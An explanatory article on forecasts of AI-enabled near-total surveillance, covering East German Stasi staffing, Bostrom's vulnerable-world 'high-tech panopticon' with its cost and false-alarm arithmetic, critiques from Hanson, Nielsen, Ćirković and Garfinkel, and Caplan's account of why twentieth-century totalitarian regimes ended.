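# Scenarios and forecasts of AI-enabled total surveillance

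## What counts as near-total surveillance, and what a scenario claims

AI-enabled total surveillance is a possible future in which machines record and interpret what nearly everyone does, nearly all the time, for a government or some other body that can act on the results. Since the 2000s, philosophers, AI safety researchers, security scholars, technology executives and governments have published descriptions of it. Some fear it as the foundation of a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Others discuss it as something humanity might have to accept to keep small groups from using very destructive technologies. They disagree about how soon it could come, partly because "surveillance" can mean anything from a single street camera to police monitoring of every citizen's conversations at home.

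From here on, near-total surveillance means monitoring almost everyone, almost all the time, and interpreting the results soon enough to act on them. There is no agreed numerical threshold for "almost". "Soon enough" depends on what the operator wants to prevent. It means within seconds for a stabbing, but perhaps within months for the founding of an opposition party.

### The four stages

Collection is recording, such as a camera filming a street, a phone logging its position, or an official opening a letter. Identification ties the record to a person. Interpretation is working out what the record means. Intervention is what the operator then does in response, such as making an arrest or refusing a travel permit. Each stage is limited to the output of the one before it.

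Consider a hypothetical city with 100,000 street cameras, where nobody watches the footage and it is overwritten after thirty days. The city would rank near the top of any table of cameras per resident, and its collection of street footage would be nearly complete. But the police look at the footage only after a victim complains, and an officer then has to recognise the face. By that time the thief is in another town. Software that matches faces against a register would solve only the identification problem. The police would then know who passed which corner and when, but not which two of those people were planning a strike and which were walking home.

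Suppose, for illustration, that cameras record 90 percent of what people do in public, software correctly identifies the person in 90 percent of the recordings, and analysts look at 1 percent of the recordings with a name attached. Then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081, so less than 1 percent of what people do in public would get through these three stages, before counting whether police respond. Perfect cameras and face matching would raise the figure only to 1 percent.

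Stored recordings are a borderline case. A state that keeps its footage for decades can interpret it later, when analysis is cheaper. By then it is too late to prevent what was recorded, but the state can still punish people for it, and people who expect this may be careful about what they say now.

A system can also cover all four stages and get one of them wrong. *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015), a German reader on the East German secret police, includes a joke East Germans told about this. A man writes to his relatives in the West that their parcel has arrived and that he has buried the hand grenades and machine guns in the garden. The secret police read the letter, believe it and dig up the garden. A week later he writes to tell his relatives about the digging and to say they can send the tulip bulbs now.

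### What it took to watch a country by hand

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, existed from 1950 until the end of 1989 and is the usual benchmark for surveillance before AI. On 31 October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees. Münkel reports that this was one for roughly every 180 residents, while the Soviet KGB had one for nearly every 600. According to the Stasi Records Archive (BStU), the Stasi also had 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who secretly informed on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Münkel's ratio implies a population of about 16.4 million, so the combined 280,000 people amounted to one watcher for every 59 residents, which is consistent with the popular figure of about 60.

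The number of informers is less certain than the number of staff. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs had raised the accepted estimate from 174,000 to 189,000. The archive's online glossary, Stasi-Mediathek, also gives about 189,000, of whom 173,000 worked for the counter-intelligence units. According to a printed paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2013), the book *Stasi konkret* gave a figure of 109,000 for informers active at the end and accused the archive of inflating the total by extrapolation. With 109,000 informers, the ratio is one watcher to 82 residents.

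Many of these people were not watchers in the usual sense. Gieseke notes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* that the full-time total includes a guards regiment, passport controllers at the border and shop assistants in the Politburo's housing estate. About 30,000 of the informer files concerned people who lent a flat, a telephone or a letterbox for secret contacts. Fewer than 4,000 informers had the task of infiltrating groups that the ministry regarded as hostile.

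The table applies these ratios to a country of 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of China or India. Its last column assumes that every watcher works forty hours a week and spends all of that time watching one resident at a time.

| Who counts as a watcher | Residents per watcher | Watchers needed for 1.4 billion people | Attention per resident per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGB employees (Soviet ratio) | nearly 600 | 2.3 million | 4 minutes |
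| Stasi full-time staff | 180 | 7.8 million | 13 minutes |
| Stasi staff and 109,000 informers | 82 | 17 million | 29 minutes |
| Stasi staff and 189,000 informers | 59 | 24 million | 41 minutes |

Someone who is awake sixteen hours a day has 112 waking hours a week. Forty-one minutes is 0.6 percent of that. To follow every resident one to one through every waking hour, a state would need 2.8 watchers per person, or 3.9 billion watchers for 1.4 billion people, almost three times the population. This estimate is crude, because an informer in a seminar room hears twenty people at once and most waking hours contain nothing of interest to a secret police. But even if each watcher could follow ten people at a time, the country would need 390 million watchers.

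### The analysis bottleneck

The analysis bottleneck is the limit that scarce human attention sets on how much recorded material gets examined. In East Germany it appeared wherever the ministry bought machines to collect material. In the late 1980s the ministry's equipment could tap up to 4,000 domestic telephone calls at once, but according to Münkel it had far too few staff to evaluate them. The responsible department had just over 1,000 employees, even though it had grown by 271 percent between 1968 and 1982, more than twice as fast as the ministry as a whole.

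The same was true of the post. Machines in the Leipzig district could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters per shift, but the ministry did not have enough staff to run such machines at full capacity everywhere and read the letters. An internal thesis claimed that one evaluator got through about 800 letters a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 36 seconds to read each letter, in varying handwriting, and check it against a growing list of suspicious features. Münkel justifiably doubts the claim.

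The ministry automated some of the selection. In the mid-1980s its technicians learned to recognise a West German telephone number from the electrical impulses of dialling and to compare it with a database of targets. CIA's *West Arbeit des MfS* estimates that 30,000 to 40,000 West German telephones were continuously monitored. People still had to work out what the callers meant, and the department responsible produced some 100,000 reports a year at its peak. The department also had other sources, but even if every report had come from the monitored telephones, that would have been about three per telephone per year.

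Hiring more people had limits. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered that staff numbers should in principle rise no further. Gieseke lists his reasons: the strained economy, cuts in planned funds, the small birth cohorts then reaching working age, and the security risk posed by a large staff. Growth fell from about four percent a year to under two, and stopped in 1987. Human watchers need wages and housing, they are drawn from the general labour force, and any of them may leak secrets. Predictions that language models will remove the bottleneck therefore also imply that surveillance will cost less and depend less on the loyalty of staff.

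### Possibly watched, always watched

Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a late eighteenth-century prison design, placed an unseen inspector at the centre of a ring of cells. He could watch only a few prisoners at once, but all of them had to assume he might be watching them. The telescreens in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) create the same uncertainty about whether the police are watching. Near-total surveillance would end this uncertainty because something would always be watching each person.

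East Germans lived with Bentham's version. Students took it for granted that at least two informers sat in every seminar group, and many people believed that the Stasi listened to practically every telephone call. The ministry encouraged such beliefs and hid the fact that it could not watch people that closely. Münkel records that many acts of resistance remained unsolved. Bluff can go a long way toward keeping a population docile, but it is not enough for an operator who must stop every single person from building a weapon. The people most worth catching may act anyway, and only real coverage at all four stages would find them.

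### Five kinds of text about the future

Published accounts of total surveillance make different sorts of claim, and an objection that sinks one may leave another untouched.

In a thought experiment, we suppose that something is true and consider what would follow or what we ought to think. One example is Nick Bostrom's high-tech panopticon, in which everyone wears a camera and microphone, and AI interprets the feed. A critic has to show that the conclusion does not follow from the premises or that the premises are inconsistent, and cannot object merely that nobody has built the device.

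A scenario describes a course of events as possible or plausible, sometimes with a probability. A critic looks for a step that could not happen, or that is much less likely than the scenario requires. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). One wrong detail therefore proves little, and authors should expect several, but a scenario fails if the step that all the others depend on is wrong.

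Forecasts give a date, a probability or both, and can be checked against events. "By 2030 this country will identify every pedestrian in its capital" is false if the country is not doing so when 2030 ends. Checking forecasts that give probabilities takes more cases. A single event given a 30 percent chance can happen without showing that the forecast was wrong, but about thirty of a hundred such events should happen, and if seventy do, the forecaster's probabilities were much too low. Readers tend to take scenarios with a year in the title as forecasts, whether or not they were intended that way.

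Warnings are harder to test because they are meant to prevent the harm they describe. A warning is a claim that harm will or may come unless somebody acts. If somebody acts and the harm does not come, believers and sceptics can both say they were right. Evidence about the mechanism counts against a warning if it shows that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted, or that the proposed remedy does not address its cause.

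An official target is a statement of intent by a body with a budget. A missed deadline counts against the plan but is little evidence about whether the goal is possible. Claims that a target has been met also need checking, because the officials who report success were usually responsible for achieving it, and because targets tend to be set for things that are easy to count. A ministry can install every camera it promised without getting any better at interpreting the footage. The test of success is deployment, meaning that the system is in use and not just announced or bought.

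### Four questions for every case

The first question about any account is which of the four stages it treats as solved. Many authors argue at length for one stage and assume the other three in passing, but the difficulty often lies in the stages they assume.

Who operates the system also matters, because a ruling party, a company, a world body and a small group in the middle of a coup start with different powers to compel people and have different people to fear.

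A surveillance apparatus can grow for decades on general mistrust and a rising budget. The East German record therefore gives some reason for caution about scenarios that attribute the move to near-total surveillance to a single shock, as they often do, such as a terrorist attack or a sudden jump in what AI can do. The Ministry for State Security did expand its network of informers so that nothing like the workers' uprising of June 1953 would surprise it again. But its staff grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, in years of détente, and Gieseke finds no direct link between recruitment and threats to the party's power at the time.

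The last question is when near-total surveillance is supposed to arrive. An account that gives a date can turn out to be early, late or wrong, but without a date, readers can check only whether the stages it assumes have come any closer.

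## Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, asked what humanity should do if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city. He answered that for some such discoveries, states might have to monitor every person on Earth in real time. His sketch of such a system, the High-tech Panopticon, fills one long paragraph. Most of his critics have challenged the much longer argument that leads up to it.

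### From easy bombs to universal monitoring

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, or the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu together.

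He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. His route from there to surveillance has five steps:

1. Some future technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction easily.
2. A few people would use it even if they were certain to face punishment.
3. Halting research, changing what people want, censoring information and restricting materials would not reliably stop them.
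4. States could stop them only by noticing the preparations and intervening in time, everywhere in the world.
5. The warning may come too late to start building the necessary system.

If all five hold, humanity has a reason to develop the capacity for near-total surveillance in advance. Bostrom writes that the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

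Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals to do things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of. Even well-run states have murders. Second, global governance is limited, so nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Many actors want money, status or comfort, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

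In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this residual would probably devastate civilization. His example is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb needs only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody could have known that before physicists worked it out. Both the ease of use and the damage per use matter. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough.

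The second step depends on the size of the world's population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, whether out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. One in a million of today's 8.2 billion people is 8,200. If the threat of prison failed to deter a tenth of them and each destroyed a city, the world would lose 820 cities.

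Bostrom then considers the other remedies. Stopping technological development would require ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Differential technological development, his term for slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research, gains time but does not help where defence stays harder than attack. Secrecy works until somebody else makes the same discovery. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for things as common as glass and batteries.

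Bostrom argues that changing even many people's motives would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers it would take to devastate civilization with a given black ball. It might take one, if the weapon kills everyone, or it might take thousands. Bostrom spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude. Suppose the residual has 10,000 members and the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, a range of four orders of magnitude. Turning half of these would-be mass murderers into harmless citizens lowers the residual by log₁₀(2), or 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That is 7.5 percent of the range, so the risk falls by only 7.5 percent. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

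That leaves preventive policing, and Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to opt out when a pathogen could kill billions. He compares a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Preventive policing therefore needs global governance, although he notes that a dominant superpower able to impose the system in an emergency would also be enough.

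Surveillance does much less against the other vulnerabilities the paper describes. If a new weapon gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, watching citizens does not restrain their government, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could equally make matters worse. When damage builds up from many small acts, as with greenhouse gases, governments can usually punish polluters afterwards. The case for the panopticon therefore depends mainly on weapons that individuals could make cheaply and quickly.

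The fifth step explains why Bostrom does not advise waiting to build the monitoring system until it is needed. A blogger might work out how anybody could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments only days or hours to respond, while building the system would take many years. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might activate it.

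### The freedom tag

In the vignette, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens to the feed and decides what to do. The officer can use an audio link to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

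Wearers may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them adequately, which Bostrom says includes most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. The tag is therefore only the mobile part of a system that also has sensors in homes, offices and cars. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the authorities could watch people type and see what was on their screens.

The system has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Software and human overseers also monitor the freedom officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses. He also suggests variants in which mixed-reality glasses replace the necklace, or only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags. In another version, the software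 sends an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them vote for further investigation.

Of the four stages, collection and identification are easy once everyone wears a tag. Bostrom gives intervention a few sentences, although a response unit that arrives quickly in Singapore may take a day to reach a farm in Siberia. The vignette also assumes that interpretation works, and this assumption most needs defending. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says interpretation depends on factors such as how long the preparations take, whether anyone can observe them, and whether they differ from behaviour that society wants to allow. In the world of easy bombs, for example, a man fitting a metal object between two sheets of glass could be making a bomb or doing ordinary work as a glazier.

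### Drift or shock

Bostrom describes two political routes to the panopticon. In the first, society drifts into it without any big shock. Collecting and analysing information gets easier, people find the results convenient, and eventually one more step completes the system. The conveniences he lists include consumer applications, targeted advertising, preventing child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and, for authoritarian regimes, suppressing political opposition. The growth of the East German secret police gives this idea some historical support.

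The other route is a crash programme after a Type-1 vulnerability has become frighteningly clear. Bostrom expects that once a few great cities lay in ruins, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, and a panopticon would look like an urgent priority. Without such clear evidence, the will to act may never form. His own account of the Cold War gives reason to doubt that a shock would work worldwide. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. A shock might persuade each state to watch its own citizens, but the argument also requires states to agree on a common standard and enforce it on those that refuse.

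Bostrom writes early on that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global governance because readers already know them well, but he later names several. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believe that everything is on the record might become bland and guarded. A captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to govern. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these downsides. He claims only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh.

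### What US$140 a year has to cover

Bostrom suggests that the system may soon be affordable. In support, he writes that the entire world population could be under continuous monitoring for less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140. This hypothetical figure is for the whole service rather than the price of a tag. He does not calculate what the system would actually cost.

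The percentage depends on how one measures world output. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so US$140 per person comes to US$1.08 trillion. That is 1.2 percent of that year's world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly US$88 trillion), or 0.8 percent at purchasing power parity (roughly US$135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim is therefore correct on one measure and slightly off on the other.

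This hardly matters for the argument, since a government that feared for its cities would pay 1.2 percent as readily as 0.8. Who pays matters more, because US$140 per person per year is a fifth of national output in a country that produces US$700 per person. Since the argument requires every country to take part, richer countries would have to cover most of the bill in the poorest ones.

Interpretation is the cost that has changed most since Bostrom wrote, because AI models can now take in video directly. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of data. Suppose a model turns each second of low-resolution video with sound into 100 tokens, and the operator pays US$0.10 per million tokens. Both figures are illustrative assumptions, chosen to be favourable to the panopticon. The cost for one wearer is then:

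- 16 waking hours × 3,600 seconds = 57,600 seconds of video per day
- 57,600 seconds × 100 tokens = 5.76 million tokens per day
- 5.76 million tokens × US$0.10 per million = about US$0.58 per day
- US$0.576 × 365 days = about US$210 per year

On these assumptions, interpretation alone costs one and a half times Bostrom's figure for the entire system. This cost is proportional to the price of tokens.

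| Price per million tokens | Interpretation per wearer per year | Interpretation for 8.2 billion wearers |
|---|---|---|
| US$1.00 | US$2,102 | US$17.2 trillion |
| US$0.10 | US$210 | US$1.7 trillion |
| US$0.067 | US$140 | US$1.1 trillion |
| US$0.01 | US$21 | US$0.2 trillion |

This estimate leaves out the tags, transmission, storage and staff. A modest stream of 200 kilobits per second would produce 1.4 gigabytes per wearer per day, or about 12 billion gigabytes per day for the whole world. The estimate also assumes a single camera view, and using four would roughly quadruple the video cost. It doesn't account for memory either. A model that processes each minute once and keeps no record of it cannot connect a purchase in March with a different purchase in June, and repeatedly processing old material costs more.

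Simple software could also cut the cost by discarding the hours in which a wearer sits still at a desk. If only a tenth of the footage reached the expensive model, the cost would fall from US$210 to US$21, so Bostrom's figure of US$140 looks optimistic but not absurd. A human watcher who covered the same 5,840 hours for US$140 would earn 2.4 cents an hour. Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, though this follows only if the system works as he describes.

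### The false alarms

Suppose that 8.2 billion people wear tags and one in a million is a plotter. Suppose also that the software wrongly flags an innocent wearer on one day in 1,000 on average, or about once every 2.7 years, and that a freedom officer takes ten minutes to review each flag.

The software would then raise about 8.2 million flags a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 1.37 million hours, or about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. If each officer works 220 days a year, about 280,000 would be needed. That is about the size of the Stasi's staff and informers combined, for a population 500 times as large. At US$50,000 per officer, this would add less than US$2 per wearer to the yearly cost. In this example, the analysis bottleneck has nearly disappeared, and the world could easily afford the officers.

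A worse problem is that almost every flag would be false. If the software flags each of the 8,200 plotters once a year, about 22 true flags arrive each day among 8.2 million false ones, or one in 365,000. An officer who reviews 48 flags per shift would meet a real plotter about once every 7,600 shifts, or once in 35 years. The officer would have ten minutes to recognise that one case, after years of reviewing glaziers, hobby chemists and people rehearsing plays. Bostrom's frightened public would accept a hundred innocent prisoners for each plotter. To reach even that ratio, the officers would have to dismiss all but one in 3,650 of the false flags without dismissing any of the true ones.

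Bostrom's variant with citizen reviewers would also require a lot of labor. If 100 citizens review each flag, the system needs 820 million reviews a day, so every person on Earth would have to spend ten minutes every ten days watching a stranger.

The assumed error rate of one false flag per 1,000 days is already demanding. If the software judges each of the 960 waking minutes in a day separately, it can make only one such mistake in 960,000 judgements. If engineers cut the rate a thousandfold, to one false flag per million innocent wearer-days, the system would raise 8,200 false flags a day, which about 170 officers could review in a shift. Roughly one flag in 365 would be genuine, and police could investigate all of the flags properly.

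A classifier tuned to raise fewer false alarms generally misses more real plotters, a trade-off that existing police systems also face. Bostrom's argument leaves little room for misses. If the panopticon stops 99.9 percent of 8,200 plotters, eight get through. Civilization would survive the eight destroyed cities that could result from easily made bombs, but not a pathogen that kills billions from one release. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 8,200, the system's chance of missing any given plotter must be no more than about one in 800,000. The panopticon is therefore most believable as a defence against moderately destructive weapons, but the strongest reason to build it is the threat from weapons against which it would have to be almost perfect.

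### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a comment on an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questions the step about technology. He notes that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, but he has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these. He also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapon lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

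This is good evidence against the idea that the world has been sliding steadily towards easy mass destruction. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball could appear suddenly. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an American chief of staff who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Bringing two lumps of metal together quickly does not look like a way to destroy a city until one understands a great deal of physics. Nielsen also calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion costs around US$50,000 at wholesale prices, so energy is not what makes such bombs expensive. The world is protected because nobody knows an easy way to make the fissile material.

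Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide normally smothers flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and use its oxygen, so the first chemist to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilization could be close to discovering what he calls a "recipe for ruin" and have no accident statistics that would reveal the danger.

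The reply to Hanson also makes Bostrom's hypothesis hard to test, because if a lack of warning signs is no evidence against it, little else can be. Nielsen accepts that it is not testable in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. Whether a technology is ruinous also depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines, as is a virus in a population with immunity. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, and he thinks many technologists assume the friendly version without arguing for it. He suspects that people's views depend heavily on their training, since physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce shocking results and economists mostly have not. That is a reason for both camps to be less confident, but it gives governments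 very little guidance on how much liberty to trade for safety.

Hanson also objects to how Bostrom gets from his premises to a reason for policy. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and Hanson worries that unlikely, extreme scenarios make bad policy too. He thinks anyone who searches for overlooked benefits of stronger governance should search equally hard for overlooked harms. Bostrom's defence is that he never claimed to provide the full comparison. This is fair, but it leaves readers with a case for the benefits and no assessment of the harms.

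### Antidotes and tyrants

Defenders of open, rapid technological progress dispute the claim that gentler remedies fall short. They argue that dangerous inventions can have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would blunt an engineered pathogen, and people who feared bombs could live further apart. If every dangerous invention has an antidote that can be discovered, developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives before the danger or at the same time. If the antidote comes later, faster development shortens the dangerous interval.

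The argument for faster progress works for dangers that society can survive for a while. If a vaccine would normally arrive ten years after the pathogen, doubling the pace of research cuts the wait to five. In Bostrom's worst cases, society has only days. He also doubts that every danger has an antidote, and suggests that nuclear weapons may not have one. Relying on faster progress requires assuming that antidotes exist and will arrive soon enough, and neither assumption is safer than assuming that a surveillance system would work.

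A stronger objection from the same side is that the panopticon might not reduce total risk. A government charged with preventing the end of the world must first stay in power, so it would come to treat opposition as a danger to humanity. It would have reasons to block any technology that might shift power to others, and to develop the most destructive weapons for its own use. States have killed on a scale that no lone fanatic has matched. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years using little more than rifles and notebooks, and a panopticon might keep such a regime in power permanently.

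The dispute is partly about probabilities that nobody knows. If the chance of a Type-1 catastrophe this century is 10 percent and a worldwide panopticon would remove nine tenths of it, the panopticon lowers the risk by 9 percentage points. It does net harm if it also creates a more than 9 percent chance of a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe. The more likely someone thinks black balls are, and the sturdier they think institutions are, the more reason they have to favour building it.

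Bostrom grants that the risk of tyranny is real, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in panic, and that some added risk might be worth accepting. He remarks in a note that an AI police force would presumably let a ruler stay in power without killing large parts of the population. This is not very reassuring, because while reliable machine police remove one motive for mass murder, they also remove the fear of revolt that now restrains rulers who have other motives.

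### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković questions two assumptions in the case against other remedies, though he presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it. One assumption is that inventions come out of the urn more or less at random. Ćirković, an astronomer, thinks researchers should first map the possible technologies in the urn, recording which inventions depend on which others and where the dangerous ones lie, much like the technology trees in strategy games. A car owner whose engine fails takes it to a mechanic who understands how the parts work together, rather than replacing every part or monitoring all of them continuously. With a similar understanding of technology, governments could steer research away from black balls before anyone had to police the whole population.

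Bostrom expects the objection that the space of technologies is too large to map, and he answers with a list of confident predictions of impossibility that turned out wrong. A more serious problem is that the apocalyptic residual could use a good map to find dangerous technologies. Bostrom himself says that risk assessment in general can increase danger by spreading hazardous information. The mapmakers would need to keep their most important findings secret, a remedy he has already judged to be a stopgap.

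The other assumption is that the apocalyptic residual is more or less given. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule helps create the residual by radicalising people. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites an alien civilisation to invade. Ćirković fears that more surveillance creates more people who want to destroy everything, which then seems to justify still more surveillance. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people who might join the residual.

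A character in a novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect. If halving the residual removes only 5 to 10 percent of the risk, as Bostrom's logarithmic arithmetic suggests, deradicalisation is a weak remedy. But a surveillance state that doubled the residual would then add only a similar amount of risk, so the vicious circle would be slower than Ćirković fears. Ćirković's proposals do better against weapons that require many people to act, because even a partial reduction in the residual could prevent their use.

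### Surveillance that reveals less

The last group of critics accepts that the world may need very effective surveillance but disputes that it has to be as intrusive as the freedom tag. Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *The future of surveillance*, gives the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer can open it and see everything the owner carries, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With an accurate bomb-sniffing dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb, and the owner can hear whether the dog barked. Garfinkel hopes that software can play a similar role by screening data so that people see only what it flags. Outsiders can also audit one program more easily than thousands of officers. Using software also makes it less likely that someone will search the data for a former girlfriend, an abuse common enough at the US National Security Agency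 to have its own slang term, LoveInt.

Cryptography extends the idea. Suppose somebody robs three banks. To find out whose phones were near all three, police would traditionally collect tens of thousands of records from nearby phone masts and search them for repeated names. Garfinkel describes a 2014 protocol that outputs only the names in all three sets and reveals nothing else. It uses secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. A 2015 protocol finds mismatches between companies' tax records without disclosing them, and he believes Estonia's government has used it. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let an agency prove that it is still following an approved procedure without publishing the details.

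Bostrom hopes for a system in which several independent bodies must consent before anyone sees a recording. Nielsen goes further and proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while suppressing catastrophic risks, though he doesn't offer a design. He is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA have done relatively little harm to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average citizen. He expects that designers have many easy improvements left to try, because most surveillance agencies have operated with little outside oversight and no competition.

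These proposals are most convincing when the investigator can say exactly what to look for, such as a phone that was near three banks or the smell of explosives. The panopticon has to recognise preparations for an attack with a weapon that perhaps nobody had heard of the week before. No one can specify those preparations in advance, so the software has to interpret everything a person does and report whatever looks odd. In the example above, that means opening 8.2 million innocent people's bags every day.

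Cheap automation also removes the protection that the analysis bottleneck gave innocent people. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the example of a murder in Los Angeles, where reviewing the phone records of everyone in the area would waste too much police time. If language models can read the records for pennies, police no longer have that reason to leave people alone. Garfinkel's screen keeps people from seeing most of the data, but it also makes examining all of it affordable.

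Whoever controls the classifier software could add a new category of suspicious behaviour to every freedom tag in the world with one update, while bomb-sniffing dogs can't be retrained overnight to detect pamphlets. Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal such a change to outsiders, but only if the operator had agreed to supply them and someone outside had the power to object if the operator stopped.

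## Forecasts of permanent totalitarian rule

Critics of Bostrom's panopticon mainly fear that a tyrant would use it to stay in power permanently. Writers on global risks call this stable totalitarianism, meaning totalitarian rule that lasts for centuries or indefinitely because the usual causes of its fall no longer operate. Most of them list surveillance among the technologies that could produce it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose essay later authors still cite, thought surveillance would have little effect on how long such a regime lasts.

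### Why the twentieth-century regimes ended

Caplan wrote "The Totalitarian Threat" as a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He had posted highlights on the economics website Econlib in 2005, before the iPhone was released.

He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, using terror, a single party, an official ideology and control of the economy. Ordinary authoritarian dictatorships demand less of their subjects, and he notes that they have historically been quite durable. By this definition, totalitarian rule can end without a revolution. It ended in China when Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death, although the Communist Party still governs.

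Caplan mostly concludes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by accident, not by nature. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Without the war he started, he would probably have ruled until he died. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then softened the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers. In 1985, when the Soviet party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms.

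Caplan argues that these communist regimes ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Many people in the West believe the regimes collapsed because they did not work, but Caplan replies that they were most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

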